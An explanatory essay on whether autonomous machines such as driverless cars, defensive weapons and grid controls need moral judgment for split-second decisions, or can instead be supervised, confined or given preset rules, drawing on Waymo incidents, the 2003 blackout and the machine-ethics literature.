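# Split-second moral decisions by autonomous machines and whether humans can oversee them

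## Split-second moral decisions and the ways a human can supervise them

A split-second moral decision is a choice between actions that affect people's safety or rights, when there is less time than a person needs to deliberate. Drivers, pilots and soldiers have always made such choices, and machines now make some of them too. Driverless cars brake or swerve, and defensive guns fire at incoming rockets, sometimes before anyone could approve the action. The dispute is over whether these machines need some capacity for moral judgment, or whether people can supervise them, confine them or settle the hard choices beforehand.

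One such moment came on the morning of 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, when a driverless Waymo car was passing a queue of cars near an elementary school at 17 mph (27 km/h). A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran into the road in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency has yet to determine the probable cause.

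Nobody was in the car, and the first person to act on Waymo's side was a remote assistance agent in Michigan. These agents respond to queries from a vehicle or send it advice, but do not steer it. The agent called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact at under 6 mph and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the human driver's car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy at impact. However, the 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model.

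The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation that focuses instead on whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the time of day, the nearby school, the double-parked vehicles and the other children around. This focus suggests that much of what matters morally happened before the girl came into sight, when the car's software set its speed.

"Split second" can mean very different lengths of time. On the road it means a second or two. In missile defence the whole episode may last from seconds to minutes, but the operator gets only a small part of that. A rocket fired from tens of kilometres away, for example, can stay in the air for a minute or more. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, reports that Mantis, a German gun system for protecting military bases, can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting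 a target three kilometres away. It also reports that the operator of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has half a second to overrule the machine. Power grids and financial markets run even faster. Automatic protection can disconnect a faulty line within tens of milliseconds, and trading programs place and cancel orders in less time than that. No person can take part at that speed. If these systems involve a moral choice, such as which district loses power first, engineers made it when they chose the settings.

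### Trolley cases and ordinary situations

Much of the literature approaches these decisions through the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. Later versions give the choice to a bystander at a switch, or require pushing someone off a bridge to save the five, and people's intuitions differ between versions even though the numbers are the same. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) applied the example to driverless trains. They asked whether designers should let a train's route depend on its computer having information that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other.

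The example isolates a conflict of principles by giving the driver exactly two options and certainty about who will die on each track. Philosophers still disagree about the answer, so an engineer cannot use the case as a test with a known solution. It also fits the Santa Monica crash badly, because neither the investigators nor Waymo describe a choice between victims. Braking hard was plainly right, but whether the car should have been going more slowly is still an open question.

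Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that any everyday situation can become morally charged, because designers cannot foresee every use and setting. In one of his examples, a cat jumps onto a robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts up, and the cat sprains its ankle leaping off. In another, a warehouse robot stops abruptly to avoid a worker, who runs into it because it stopped. Some of his other examples are dilemmas. A boy chases a ball in front of a self-driving car that cannot brake in time and can avoid him only by hitting a parked car with someone inside. A care robot looks after a largely immobile patient who wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The drug would be harmless, but the robot is instructed to consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, and the wireless connection is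 down.

Scheutz then considers the obvious repairs. A designer can give the robot a list of forbidden actions, but then it may do nothing while someone suffers. If doing nothing is also forbidden, the robot will have no permitted action in some situations. The designer might then let it take whichever action scores highest on some scale of usefulness. That scale has to weigh harm to people against practical concerns such as battery use, or the robot may leave an injured person where they are because carrying them uses too much energy. Even with a good scale, the robot may lack the information it needs or the time to finish the calculations. Scheutz allows that designers can work out the answers beforehand in a limited setting, but not in an open world that keeps producing new situations.

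Scheutz concludes that, short of a ban on autonomous robots, which he calls unrealistic, the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can recognise and resolve moral situations in human-like ways. His examples make it very likely that designers will fail to foresee some harms, but it does not follow that a robot reasoning about duties and values would handle those situations well. He also says that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of. He discusses only briefly the options between a ban and full autonomy, such as a slower robot, a smaller working area or a more reliable connection to the supervisor.

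### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human supervision in terms of a loop in which a system senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out. A human is *in the loop* if the machine acts only after a person approves. A human is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

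The terms are most common in debates about weapons, where they roughly match official categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the categories in the US military's directive on autonomy. "Semi-autonomous" weapons have a human in the loop, "human-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, and lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further intervention after a person activates them, have the human out of the loop. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles because a person picks the target, even though the missile then guides itself. A human can therefore be officially in the loop but have no way to stop what happens in the last few seconds.

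A weapon can also be described as having more human supervision than the situation allows. Human Rights Watch cites a US Army account in which a human operator certifies each C-RAM target, which sounds like a human in the loop. It also quotes Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, who describes an operator with half a second to veto the machine and little inclination to do so, because the machine's judgment seems better. This reluctance reflects what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. For this reason, Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter, even with a human on the loop.

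No international definition of these weapons exists, and the American definitions are changing. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse the terms for supervised and autonomous weapons, which risks dangerous mistakes in deployment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The same month, Bloomberg reported on revised US targeting doctrine in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates each action (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). It gives the speed of future warfare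 as a reason fully autonomous systems may become necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The loop terms describe a person's role while the machine is running. They leave out a fourth arrangement, the *decision in advance*, in which designers, regulators or commanders make the moral choice beforehand and the machine carries it out. Singer comes close to this when he says of C-RAM that the human part of the decision lies mainly in the robot's initial programming. A rule that a driverless car must drive slowly past a school at drop-off time would be a decision in advance. So is the US directive's requirement, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that a weapon system complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further input from an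 operator. A machine with nobody in or on the loop may therefore still be carrying out a fairly detailed human decision. How good that decision is depends on how well its makers foresaw the situation, so Scheutz's worry about open worlds applies here too.

### The time budget

Whether a person on the loop can do anything useful is partly a matter of arithmetic. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still helps. Supervision can work only if

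*time available > time to notice + transmit + understand + choose + act*

The supervisor has to complete every step on the right-hand side, so the times add up. The "transmit" step takes almost no time for someone at the wheel, but for someone on a radio link it can take a long time or may never end.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a person appears in the road 25 metres ahead. Full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so its braking distance is 13.8 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). That leaves 11.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds at the car's current speed, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take full effect.

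| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | stops after about 17 m |
| 0.8 s | 11.1 m | stops just short of the person |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | needs about 35 m to stop; hits the person at about 42 km/h |
| 1.8 s | 25 m | hits the person at 50 km/h |

The 0.2-second reaction time represents an automated system, and the 1.5-second time represents a driver with eyes on the road. The last row adds 0.3 seconds for sending pictures to a remote driver and a command back, which leaves no room to brake. These figures are illustrative and assume a dry road, brakes that reach full force at once and a pedestrian who stands still. Real reaction times vary widely. A takeover, in which a person receives control from an automated system while it is running, can take longer than the reaction of someone already driving.

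The left-hand side of the inequality depends on the car's speed, which can be chosen. At 30 km/h, the braking distance shrinks to 5 metres, the time budget triples to 2.4 seconds, and the driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react stops with more than 7 metres to spare. This is why NHTSA can reasonably ask about the moments before the girl appeared. Even if no human could have reacted in time to prevent a crash, it may still be an open question whether someone should have arranged for more time.

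Supervision can fail even when there is time to wait. Scheutz's care robot could wait for minutes without disaster, but a dead connection makes the "transmit" term infinite, so no supervisor can help. A supervisor who has enough time can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the car's software sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car passed the bus without a crash. Because the car was standing still, the agent satisfied the inequality but still got the answer wrong, so satisfying it is necessary for useful supervision but not sufficient.

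Some policy proposals would set a minimum time for human decisions by law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that without a few seconds to think, the operator becomes a rubber stamp. Its proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defensive systems. Similarly, the original 2012 text of the Department of Defense's directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Both documents relax human control where people have the least time to decide. This is sensible if the weapon can hit only incoming rockets, but more worrying if "time-critical"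 comes to cover a wider range of targets.

### Four positions

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue in *Moral Machines* (2009) that machines that face split-second moral decisions must be able to weigh moral considerations themselves. The philosopher Peter Danielson and others question the assumption that these machines will be autonomous, since people could supervise them, confine them or slow them down. A third position is that designers, regulators and commanders should make the moral choice in advance, so that the machine only carries it out. Human Rights Watch and other opponents of autonomous weapons hold that no machine should make the decision to kill a person.

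These positions overlap. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that if the ability to develop or manage moral machines proves clearly limited, people will have to intervene more in the machines' decisions. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. If people can reliably take over within a second or two, the case for moral judgment in machines is much weaker for cars, though hardly weaker for missile defence. If a machine can safely stop and ask, how well it judges alone matters less. Where neither is possible, the quality of the machine's choices in the seconds when only it can act becomes decisive, whether those choices come from its own weighing of harms or from rules that people wrote beforehand. The answer to Danielson's question depends most on whether circumstances force the speed or somebody chose it, since a car can drive more slowly past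 a school, but a missile defence system cannot delay an incoming rocket. The objection to machines that kill depends only partly on such evidence, because some people would still object even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

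## The case for machines that make moral judgments on their own

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University, developed their case for moral judgment in machines in several papers before publishing *Moral Machines*. They coined "(ro)bots" to cover physical robots and software agents, so the same argument applies to a driverless train, a power plant's controls and a program that blocks suspicious card payments. They use the term "artificial moral agent" (AMA) for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when selecting its actions.

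### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Machines are leaving direct human oversight and working in more open and changeable settings.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation their machines will meet.
3. Some choices in those situations come too fast for a person to make.
4. A machine that ignores the harm its actions might do will sometimes cause harm it could have avoided.
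5. Therefore the machine must weigh possible harms itself when it chooses what to do.

Allen and colleagues support the first premise with the examples of driverless trains, hospital couriers and household robots, and write that autonomous systems are coming "whether we like it or not". The premise about foresight rests on how engineers build complex machines. Hundreds of them may contribute to one product, and different companies and teams make the hardware and software components, so it is possible that nobody fully understands how the finished system will respond to a complicated stream of new inputs. For the premise about speed, the 2006 paper gives the example of driverless trains, and the book adds the North American blackout of August 2003.

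The fourth premise is that people need protection from machines that do harm, whether or not the machines are to blame. A machine that does harm unknowingly may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire. Ordinary product safety covers the toaster, but Allen and colleagues think a machine that works away from its owners and responds flexibly to its surroundings needs something more, because it can do harm even when every part is working properly.

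The premises about foresight and speed do different jobs, and the conclusion needs both of them to hold in the same case:

| | A person has time to act | No person has time to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers foresaw the situation** | A person or a preset rule can decide | A preset rule can decide |
| **Designers did not foresee it** | A person can decide | The machine must judge for itself or fall back on a default, such as stopping |

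Only the cases in the bottom right-hand cell require a machine with moral judgment. One of the paper's examples falls outside it. Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, and when he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious. He called the company, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag. In another, hypothetical example, an automated medical system refuses someone's relative a life-saving operation. That would be far more serious, but there would usually still be time to call and ask a person to review the decision.

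The first premise is also less secure than "whether we like it or not" suggests. The same paper argues that moral decision-making will allow companies to deploy machines in contexts that might otherwise seem too risky. If so, some machines will leave human oversight only because someone believes they have good moral judgment, and anyone who doubts their judgment can decline to deploy them. Wallach recognised this alternative when the book came out, writing in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that either engineers must build moral decision-making into autonomous (ro)bots or society must stop extending them to ever more activities, including weapons and service robots. The argument therefore supports a choice between moral machines and fewer autonomous machines. To justify choosing moral machines, Wallach and Allen also need to show that the benefits of autonomy are worth having and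 that machines can judge well enough.

### Functional morality

*Moral Machines* sets a fairly modest standard for machines' moral judgment. Peter Danielson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its definition of a moral agent as one that monitors its own behaviour and adjusts it to avoid doing harm or neglecting a duty. Wallach and Allen call this *functional morality*. A machine can meet the standard without being conscious, having free will or bearing responsibility for what it does. Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but they agreed that engineers could work on acceptable behaviour without settling the question.

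Because the standard concerns behaviour, it suggests a behavioural test. In an earlier paper, Allen and two other co-authors considered a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a person and one by a machine, and tries to pick out the machine. The machine fails if the judge does better than chance. Allen and the co-authors saw several problems with the test, including that resembling humans might be too low a standard. Split-second decisions raise another problem, because the judge can take as long as they like to consider an action that the machine had to choose in a fraction of a second. The descriptions would therefore have to include the information the machine had at the time.

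Wallach places all technology on two axes. *Autonomy* is what the technology can do without a person. *Ethical sensitivity* is how far it can take in morally relevant facts and use them in its decisions. An article in Yale Scientific, written with Wallach's help, uses a hammer and a thermostat as examples. The hammer has no autonomy or sensitivity. The thermostat is sensitive to temperature, though not to anything moral, and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace.

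As machines move up both axes, they pass through stages. At the stage of *operational morality*, the designers make all the moral judgments. They know roughly which situations a machine will meet and program its responses, such as what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. *Functional morality* becomes necessary when designers can no longer predict the situations or the machine's behaviour, so the machine has to evaluate its options without direct instructions. *Full moral agency* would mean a machine with something like human intelligence and responsibility. In a talk from about 2018 for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Wallach said that what existed then was basically operational morality, and that he tried to play down the more speculative stages.

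On this scheme, the worrying machines are those with a lot of autonomy and little ethical sensitivity. Allen and colleagues describe the driverless trains of 2006 as "ethically oblivious". Such a train can carry hundreds of people with nobody at the controls, yet its computer cannot represent any difference between a child and a fallen branch, except perhaps in size.

More sensitivity would help only if the machine recognised when to use it. Wallach calls this the "frames problem". Before weighing any harms, a system has to detect that a situation is morally significant, work out which facts matter and judge whether it has enough of them, which takes up part of the time it has to act. In Santa Monica, a car that recognised the school and the hour as morally relevant might have slowed down before the girl appeared. This is a more practical argument for functional morality than any trolley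 case, although a simple speed rule could have had the same effect.

### Why speed matters to the design

Wallach and Allen divide approaches to building an artificial moral agent (AMA) into top-down and bottom-up. In a *top-down* design, engineers give the machine a moral theory or a set of rules, and it works out what they require in each situation. The theory might be utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, or Kant's categorical imperative, which permits acting only on principles that everyone could follow. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine learns from examples, rewards or simulated evolution, and nobody writes the rules down.

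A top-down design is hard to use in a split second because it requires so much calculation. To apply utilitarianism, a machine would have to predict the effects of each option on everyone concerned, which takes extensive knowledge of the world and of human psychology. It would also need a stopping point, because the consequences of an action go on indefinitely. Suppose a car can brake, steer left or steer right, and chooses again every tenth of a second. Over two seconds it has 3²⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 3.5 billion. If evaluating each one took a millionth of a second, the car would need 58 minutes to plan the next two seconds. Planning three seconds ahead would take about six and a half years.

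No engineer would program a car this way. Real planning software discards hopeless options early, looks only a short way ahead and settles for a good answer instead of the best one. The calculation therefore counts against working out every consequence, but much less against applying a few narrow rules. *Moral Machines* nevertheless concludes that top-down ethical theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". This is too strong if it covers every rule-based design, since some do run in real time. The book also objects to such theories because people's intuitions about right and wrong are too complex to reduce to one consistent principle, a problem that faster computers would not solve.

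Allen and colleagues also describe how an engineer might treat ethics as a set of extra constraints on a program. Some would be specific, such as obeying speed limits, and others abstract, such as never harming a human being. Some would be absolute, while the machine could stretch others for more important goals. The result would be a "bounded morality" that works as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted. It would be fast, but designers would again have to foresee the situations the machine will face, which is the problem functional morality is meant to solve.

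A bottom-up system may take weeks to train, but in an emergency it turns what its sensors detect into an action with a roughly fixed and often small amount of computation. However, designers find it hard to steer the learning towards an explicitly ethical goal, and afterwards they may be unable to say what the machine has learned. Wallach and Allen therefore favour a *hybrid*, which Allen later described as joining a top-down capacity for reflection to the fast responses of a trained system.

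In a reply to a critic in *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) also suggested that the main role of moral theories may be to identify dimensions, such as overall well-being or respect for others, along which people can evaluate actions afterwards. He wrote that the theories need not be the active reasons behind a decision in real time. He compared them to physics, since baseball outfielders can catch a ball without solving its equations of motion.

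If this is right, a hybrid machine does little moral reasoning in the split second. It acts on a disposition it acquired in training, and the reflection happens earlier or later. Its response is therefore more like a decision made in advance than the phrase "weighing moral considerations" suggests. Someone who writes a rule chooses the response and can be asked why, while people who train a disposition choose the training data and the goal, and may be surprised by the response to a new situation. Wallach and Allen would count the flexibility of a trained disposition as an advantage, because it may help the machine handle situations that no rule covers. Whether it handles them safely has to be tested.

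### Stopping and waiting for a person

Wallach and Allen acknowledge that engineers often think a robot or software bot in a difficult situation should "just stop and wait for a human to resolve the problem". They respond mostly by asking whether a good autonomous agent should alert a human overseer if everything it could do would harm someone, and whether an agent that does so is autonomous enough. The 2006 paper contains almost the same question, but there the machine would "abdicate responsibility" to its human controllers. Danielson objects that a machine can be autonomous enough for its job without meeting the definition of an artificial moral agent.

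A better reply for advocates of machine moral judgment is that stopping is also an action and can do harm. Scheutz's warehouse robot hurt a worker by stopping abruptly, and a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway endangers everyone behind it. Stopping and waiting works only if the machine can reach a safe state and a person can deal with the problem before the delay causes harm. Where both conditions hold, the premise that people are too slow to decide is false, so the case for leaving the decision to the machine fails. The remote assistance that driverless car companies now use is a practical test of how often both conditions hold.

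By 2006, computers were driving trains through the stations on London's Central Line, with human drivers still in the cab as a compromise. Allen and colleagues thought most passengers would still believe that some crises can't be programmed for and need human judgment, sometimes ethical judgment. They suspected that this faith in human flexibility might be hubris, and quoted the head of safety at the Copenhagen Metro, who considered automatic trains safe and more flexible when things go wrong. But he meant that timetables could be changed quickly, which has little to do with choosing between people on the track.

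The 2006 paper does concede that clear limits on people's ability to build or manage AMAs would call for more human intervention, and it warns against "a false reliance on autonomous systems". This fits poorly with its claim that designing AMAs is "necessary and inevitable". In the cases that motivate the argument, however, a person has no time to intervene, so more intervention there would have to mean acting earlier, by slowing the machine, confining it or not deploying it at all.

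### The blackout of August 2003

*Moral Machines* uses the blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 to argue that the world needs artificial moral agents (AMAs). In the book's account, software and automatic controls began shutting down power plants, "leaving almost no time for human intervention". The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), gives a much longer history of the event. It estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area. Power did not return to some parts of the United States for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

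The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the territory of a utility called FirstEnergy. To "trip" means to shut down automatically.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland trips |
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails, and the operators do not realise |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones about a line that has tripped and reconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
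| 14:54 | The backup computer fails too |
| 15:05 | A major transmission line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | Another major line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:41 | A third major line trips in the same way; smaller lines have begun to fail |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff about the alarm problem |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:07 | More high-voltage lines in Ohio trip |
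| 16:10:36 to 16:10:45 | Lines in Michigan trip, Ohio separates from Pennsylvania, and the Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:12 | The Northeast has split into several electrical islands |

The last few minutes fit the book's description. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003), an article on the inquiry's interim findings, reports that the loss of the Sammis-Star line closed a major path into northern Ohio and triggered the cascade. The cascade ended six minutes later, and its most destructive part took nine seconds. Protective equipment disconnected lines and generators far faster than operators in several states and a Canadian province could have understood what was happening, let alone agreed on a response.

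Earlier that afternoon, just before the first major line tripped at 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. After the trip it no longer could, and industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make it secure again. The Sammis-Star line went out a full hour after the first trip. The task force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented.

The standard remedy was to disconnect some customers on purpose. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator named Silverstein says the blackout would have remained a local Ohio problem if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 megawatts of demand. That was about an eighth of the utility's load that afternoon and about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts in the area the blackout affected. Cutting off part of Cleveland to keep the lights on from Detroit to New York is a moral decision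 somewhat like the trolley problem, but FirstEnergy had closer to an hour than a second to make it.

FirstEnergy's operators did not make the decision because they did not know one was needed. The alarm program had stalled while processing an event. When the main computer failed, it passed the stalled program to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The system had no way to warn operators that the alarms had stopped. Automatic pages reached the computer staff, who restarted the main computer but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. At the regional body that should have warned FirstEnergy, an analyst had switched off the automatic trigger of a monitoring program to fix a fault and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

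The "notice" step took nearly all the available time. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that the alarms had failed. NERC holds them partly responsible because no new alarm had arrived in all that time. The control room had also received telephone calls from neighbours and field staff, and the pens on some wall charts were drawing flat lines.

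Even with working alarms, the operators might have failed to act. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy had not trained its staff adequately for emergencies and did not show that it had an effective plan for disconnecting customers by hand. The neighbouring utility noticed an overloaded line at 15:35 and asked for a reduction in power transfers, but the line tripped six minutes later. Such reductions usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the task force calculated that this one would have done little good anyway. Human oversight failed because of poor training and planning as well as broken software.

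A machine with moral judgment might not have done better. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting valid measurements throughout the afternoon, so a second alarm program that read them could have caught the problem. Relays that automatically disconnect some customers when the voltage falls too low would also have helped. Utilities in other regions already used them, but the task force found few such safeguards in northern Ohio. Neither the alarm nor the relays would need to understand harm, because engineers decide beforehand when each should act and which customers the relays should cut off.

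In the final seconds, a power plant's control system probably had too little information to usefully weigh the consequences of staying connected. Doing so might have kept hospitals supplied for longer, or it might have wrecked the generator and delayed the recovery by weeks. The system had only the plant's own voltage and frequency readings, which were not enough to predict the outcome.

The blackout is good evidence that automatic systems can do great harm faster than anyone can intervene, and that nobody foresees every way in which large systems fail. It also shows that a machine in difficulty should not always stop. Each time a power line in Ohio shut off automatically to prevent damage, the remaining lines had to carry more power. But the blackout does not show that the machines needed moral judgment, because people had time to make the moral choice, and better monitoring or a preset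 rule could have prevented the emergency that followed.

### What Allen and Wallach have said since

Allen has continued to defend the project in a limited form. In 2011, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy told him that a machine needs to pick the appropriate action, not follow moral principles, and that nobody has any idea how to build one that follows principles on its own. Allen largely accepted that principles have exceptions. But he replied that, even if full moral agency was the wrong goal, he would need a much more detailed case about the risks to be convinced that engineers should not attempt something more modest. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who could reasonably reply that Allen's side should bear it when a machine acts too fast for anyone to correct.

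By 2022 he was putting more weight on the people around the machine. In the Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a conversation between Wallach, Colin Allen and a colleague, Wallach said that nobody had made a serious effort to build a machine capable of moral judgment until a recent program called Delphi. Delphi was a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (no relation to Colin Allen) that gave verdicts on situations typed in by the public. Allen described it as a purely bottom-up system and said it showed why designs should be hybrid. It condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and users could get it to approve of genocide if it saved enough people. Language models have improved greatly since then, and Delphi never had to act in a hurry, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a machine could do today in a split second.

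Allen proposed oversight at every stage of a product's life, from the first idea through design, programming and marketing to everyday use. He said some users of self-driving cars had died because they did not understand what "self-driving" means, and suggested that Tesla drivers, like pilots, train in simulators for situations where the software is likely to fail. The proposal assumes that a driver who knows the software's limits can step in when it reaches them. On that view, a human on the loop still has a role even when the machine makes decisions faster than a person can.

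Wallach turned to responsibility and governance. In his Carnegie Council talk, he said he basically disliked applying trolley problems to self-driving cars and suggested making responsibility a design specification, like a limit on overheating. Before building a system, its makers would have to settle who would be responsible if it failed. He expected this to steer some companies away from designs for which they might be culpable, and he welcomed that where the systems were harmful, hard to control or opaque. Under his proposal, makers would decide at the design stage whether a machine should operate without human oversight, whereas the 2006 paper had assumed this would happen anyway.

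## The case for keeping machines under human supervision

Peter Danielson had objected to that assumption in his review of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He points out that Wallach and Allen treat "independence from direct human oversight" as crucial to being an artificial moral agent (AMA). A supervised machine therefore cannot be an AMA, however well it behaves, and an engineer who sets out to build an AMA has already ruled out supervision. Danielson argues that the definition favours autonomous solutions before anyone has compared them with the alternatives, though he does not claim that supervision would always work better.

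For the same reason, he distinguishes being autonomous enough to do a job well from being autonomous enough to count as an AMA. Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicines and calls a porter whenever something blocks the corridor. If the medicines arrive on time, the robot is autonomous enough for the hospital. It may still depend on people too much to count as an AMA, but removing its ability to call a porter would not help any patient.

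### Separation and remote control

One of Danielson's alternatives is to keep machines away from most people, as factories and mines do with their robots. His everyday example is the elevator, in effect a driverless train that runs vertically. It has no trolley problem because nobody can stand on its enclosed track. It also runs without anyone overseeing it, so in one sense it is as independent as the machines Wallach and Allen have in mind. Separation is therefore an alternative to moral judgment, though Danielson lists it as an alternative to autonomy. It can also be expensive, and a city that puts its trains in tunnels cannot do the same for every car.

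Danielson's other alternative is human intervention, which for him includes controlling a machine in real time as well as having it stop and wait for someone. A surgeon controls the instruments of a surgical robot in real time and uses the robot to see better and cut more precisely. Danielson thinks this close control allows robots to work in a field with such strict ethical rules. Surgery also suits remote control unusually well. The surgeon is already watching when something goes wrong, so the "notice" step of the time budget is short. The surgeon also usually sits in the same room as the patient, so the "transmit" step takes almost no time. A remote assistant who suddenly gets a request for help from a driverless car has neither advantage.

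Keeping a person at the controls does not guarantee oversight. Danielson notes that when Los Angeles introduced refuse trucks with robotic arms, each driver gained a powerful tool but lost the colleague who might have watched how they used it. He also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that military plans for a few soldiers to run large numbers of robots would make human oversight impossible. For example, if each robot needs help once every ten minutes and each request takes 30 seconds, 20 robots will take up all of one soldier's time. Even with far fewer robots, requests that arrive together will have to wait. Such robots might well need moral judgment of their own, but only because the planners chose that ratio of robots to soldiers.

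Danielson prefers to compare machines with dogs, which people trust to follow some rules despite some temptations while the owner remains responsible. He thinks that who is held responsible also affects what engineers build. Trucks increasingly carry data recorders like those in aircraft because the companies that own them want evidence of how their drivers behave. Few private cars had one when he wrote, since the owner is usually the driver and has little reason to collect evidence against themselves. If he is right, supervision depends partly on whether the law gives someone a reason to supervise.

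### Safe machines or moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, go further than Danielson. They reject seven reasons that advocates give for building AMAs and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They put the burden of proof on those who want to build such machines, whereas Allen had put it on the sceptics. Part of the dispute is about definitions, because they count only machines whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and security. A car that brakes to avoid harming a child could be an AMA under Wallach and Allen's looser definition but not under theirs.

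Some critics of artificial moral agents (AMAs) reply to the claim that AMAs are inevitable by arguing that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Trainers make sure that a therapy dog in a care home is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and checks the caller's speech and breathing for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on those calls, but Corti only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. Even if machines will inevitably enter hospitals and battlefields, people can still choose whether to let them make moral decisions there.

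Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have always dealt with dangerous products by adding safety features or restricting their use. Lawnmowers have guards, elevator doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. To prevent harm, they argue, engineers should build safe machines and call them safe, because calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them. They apply the same reasoning to machines whose behaviour nobody can predict. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but this is harmless because it can only play Go.

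Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept that a toaster only needs to be safe and that inevitability is not in itself a reason to want something. But they argue that some machines need more than safety, and give three kinds of example:

- A machine may allow harm by doing nothing. A merely safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue them either.
- It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would when there is not enough medicine for everyone.
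- Safety may conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

In such cases, they say, the machine should decide if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. Their main example is a driverless car that has to brake in an emergency, too quickly for a person to take part in the decision.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the stronger argument about inevitability. Emergency braking shows that a car must sometimes act without human approval, but not that it must reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan's own example of a very simple AMA is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer. They classify it as an AMA because its program contains an explicit ethical principle. But engineers would have chosen that principle beforehand, and the car would only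 count the pedestrians and apply it.

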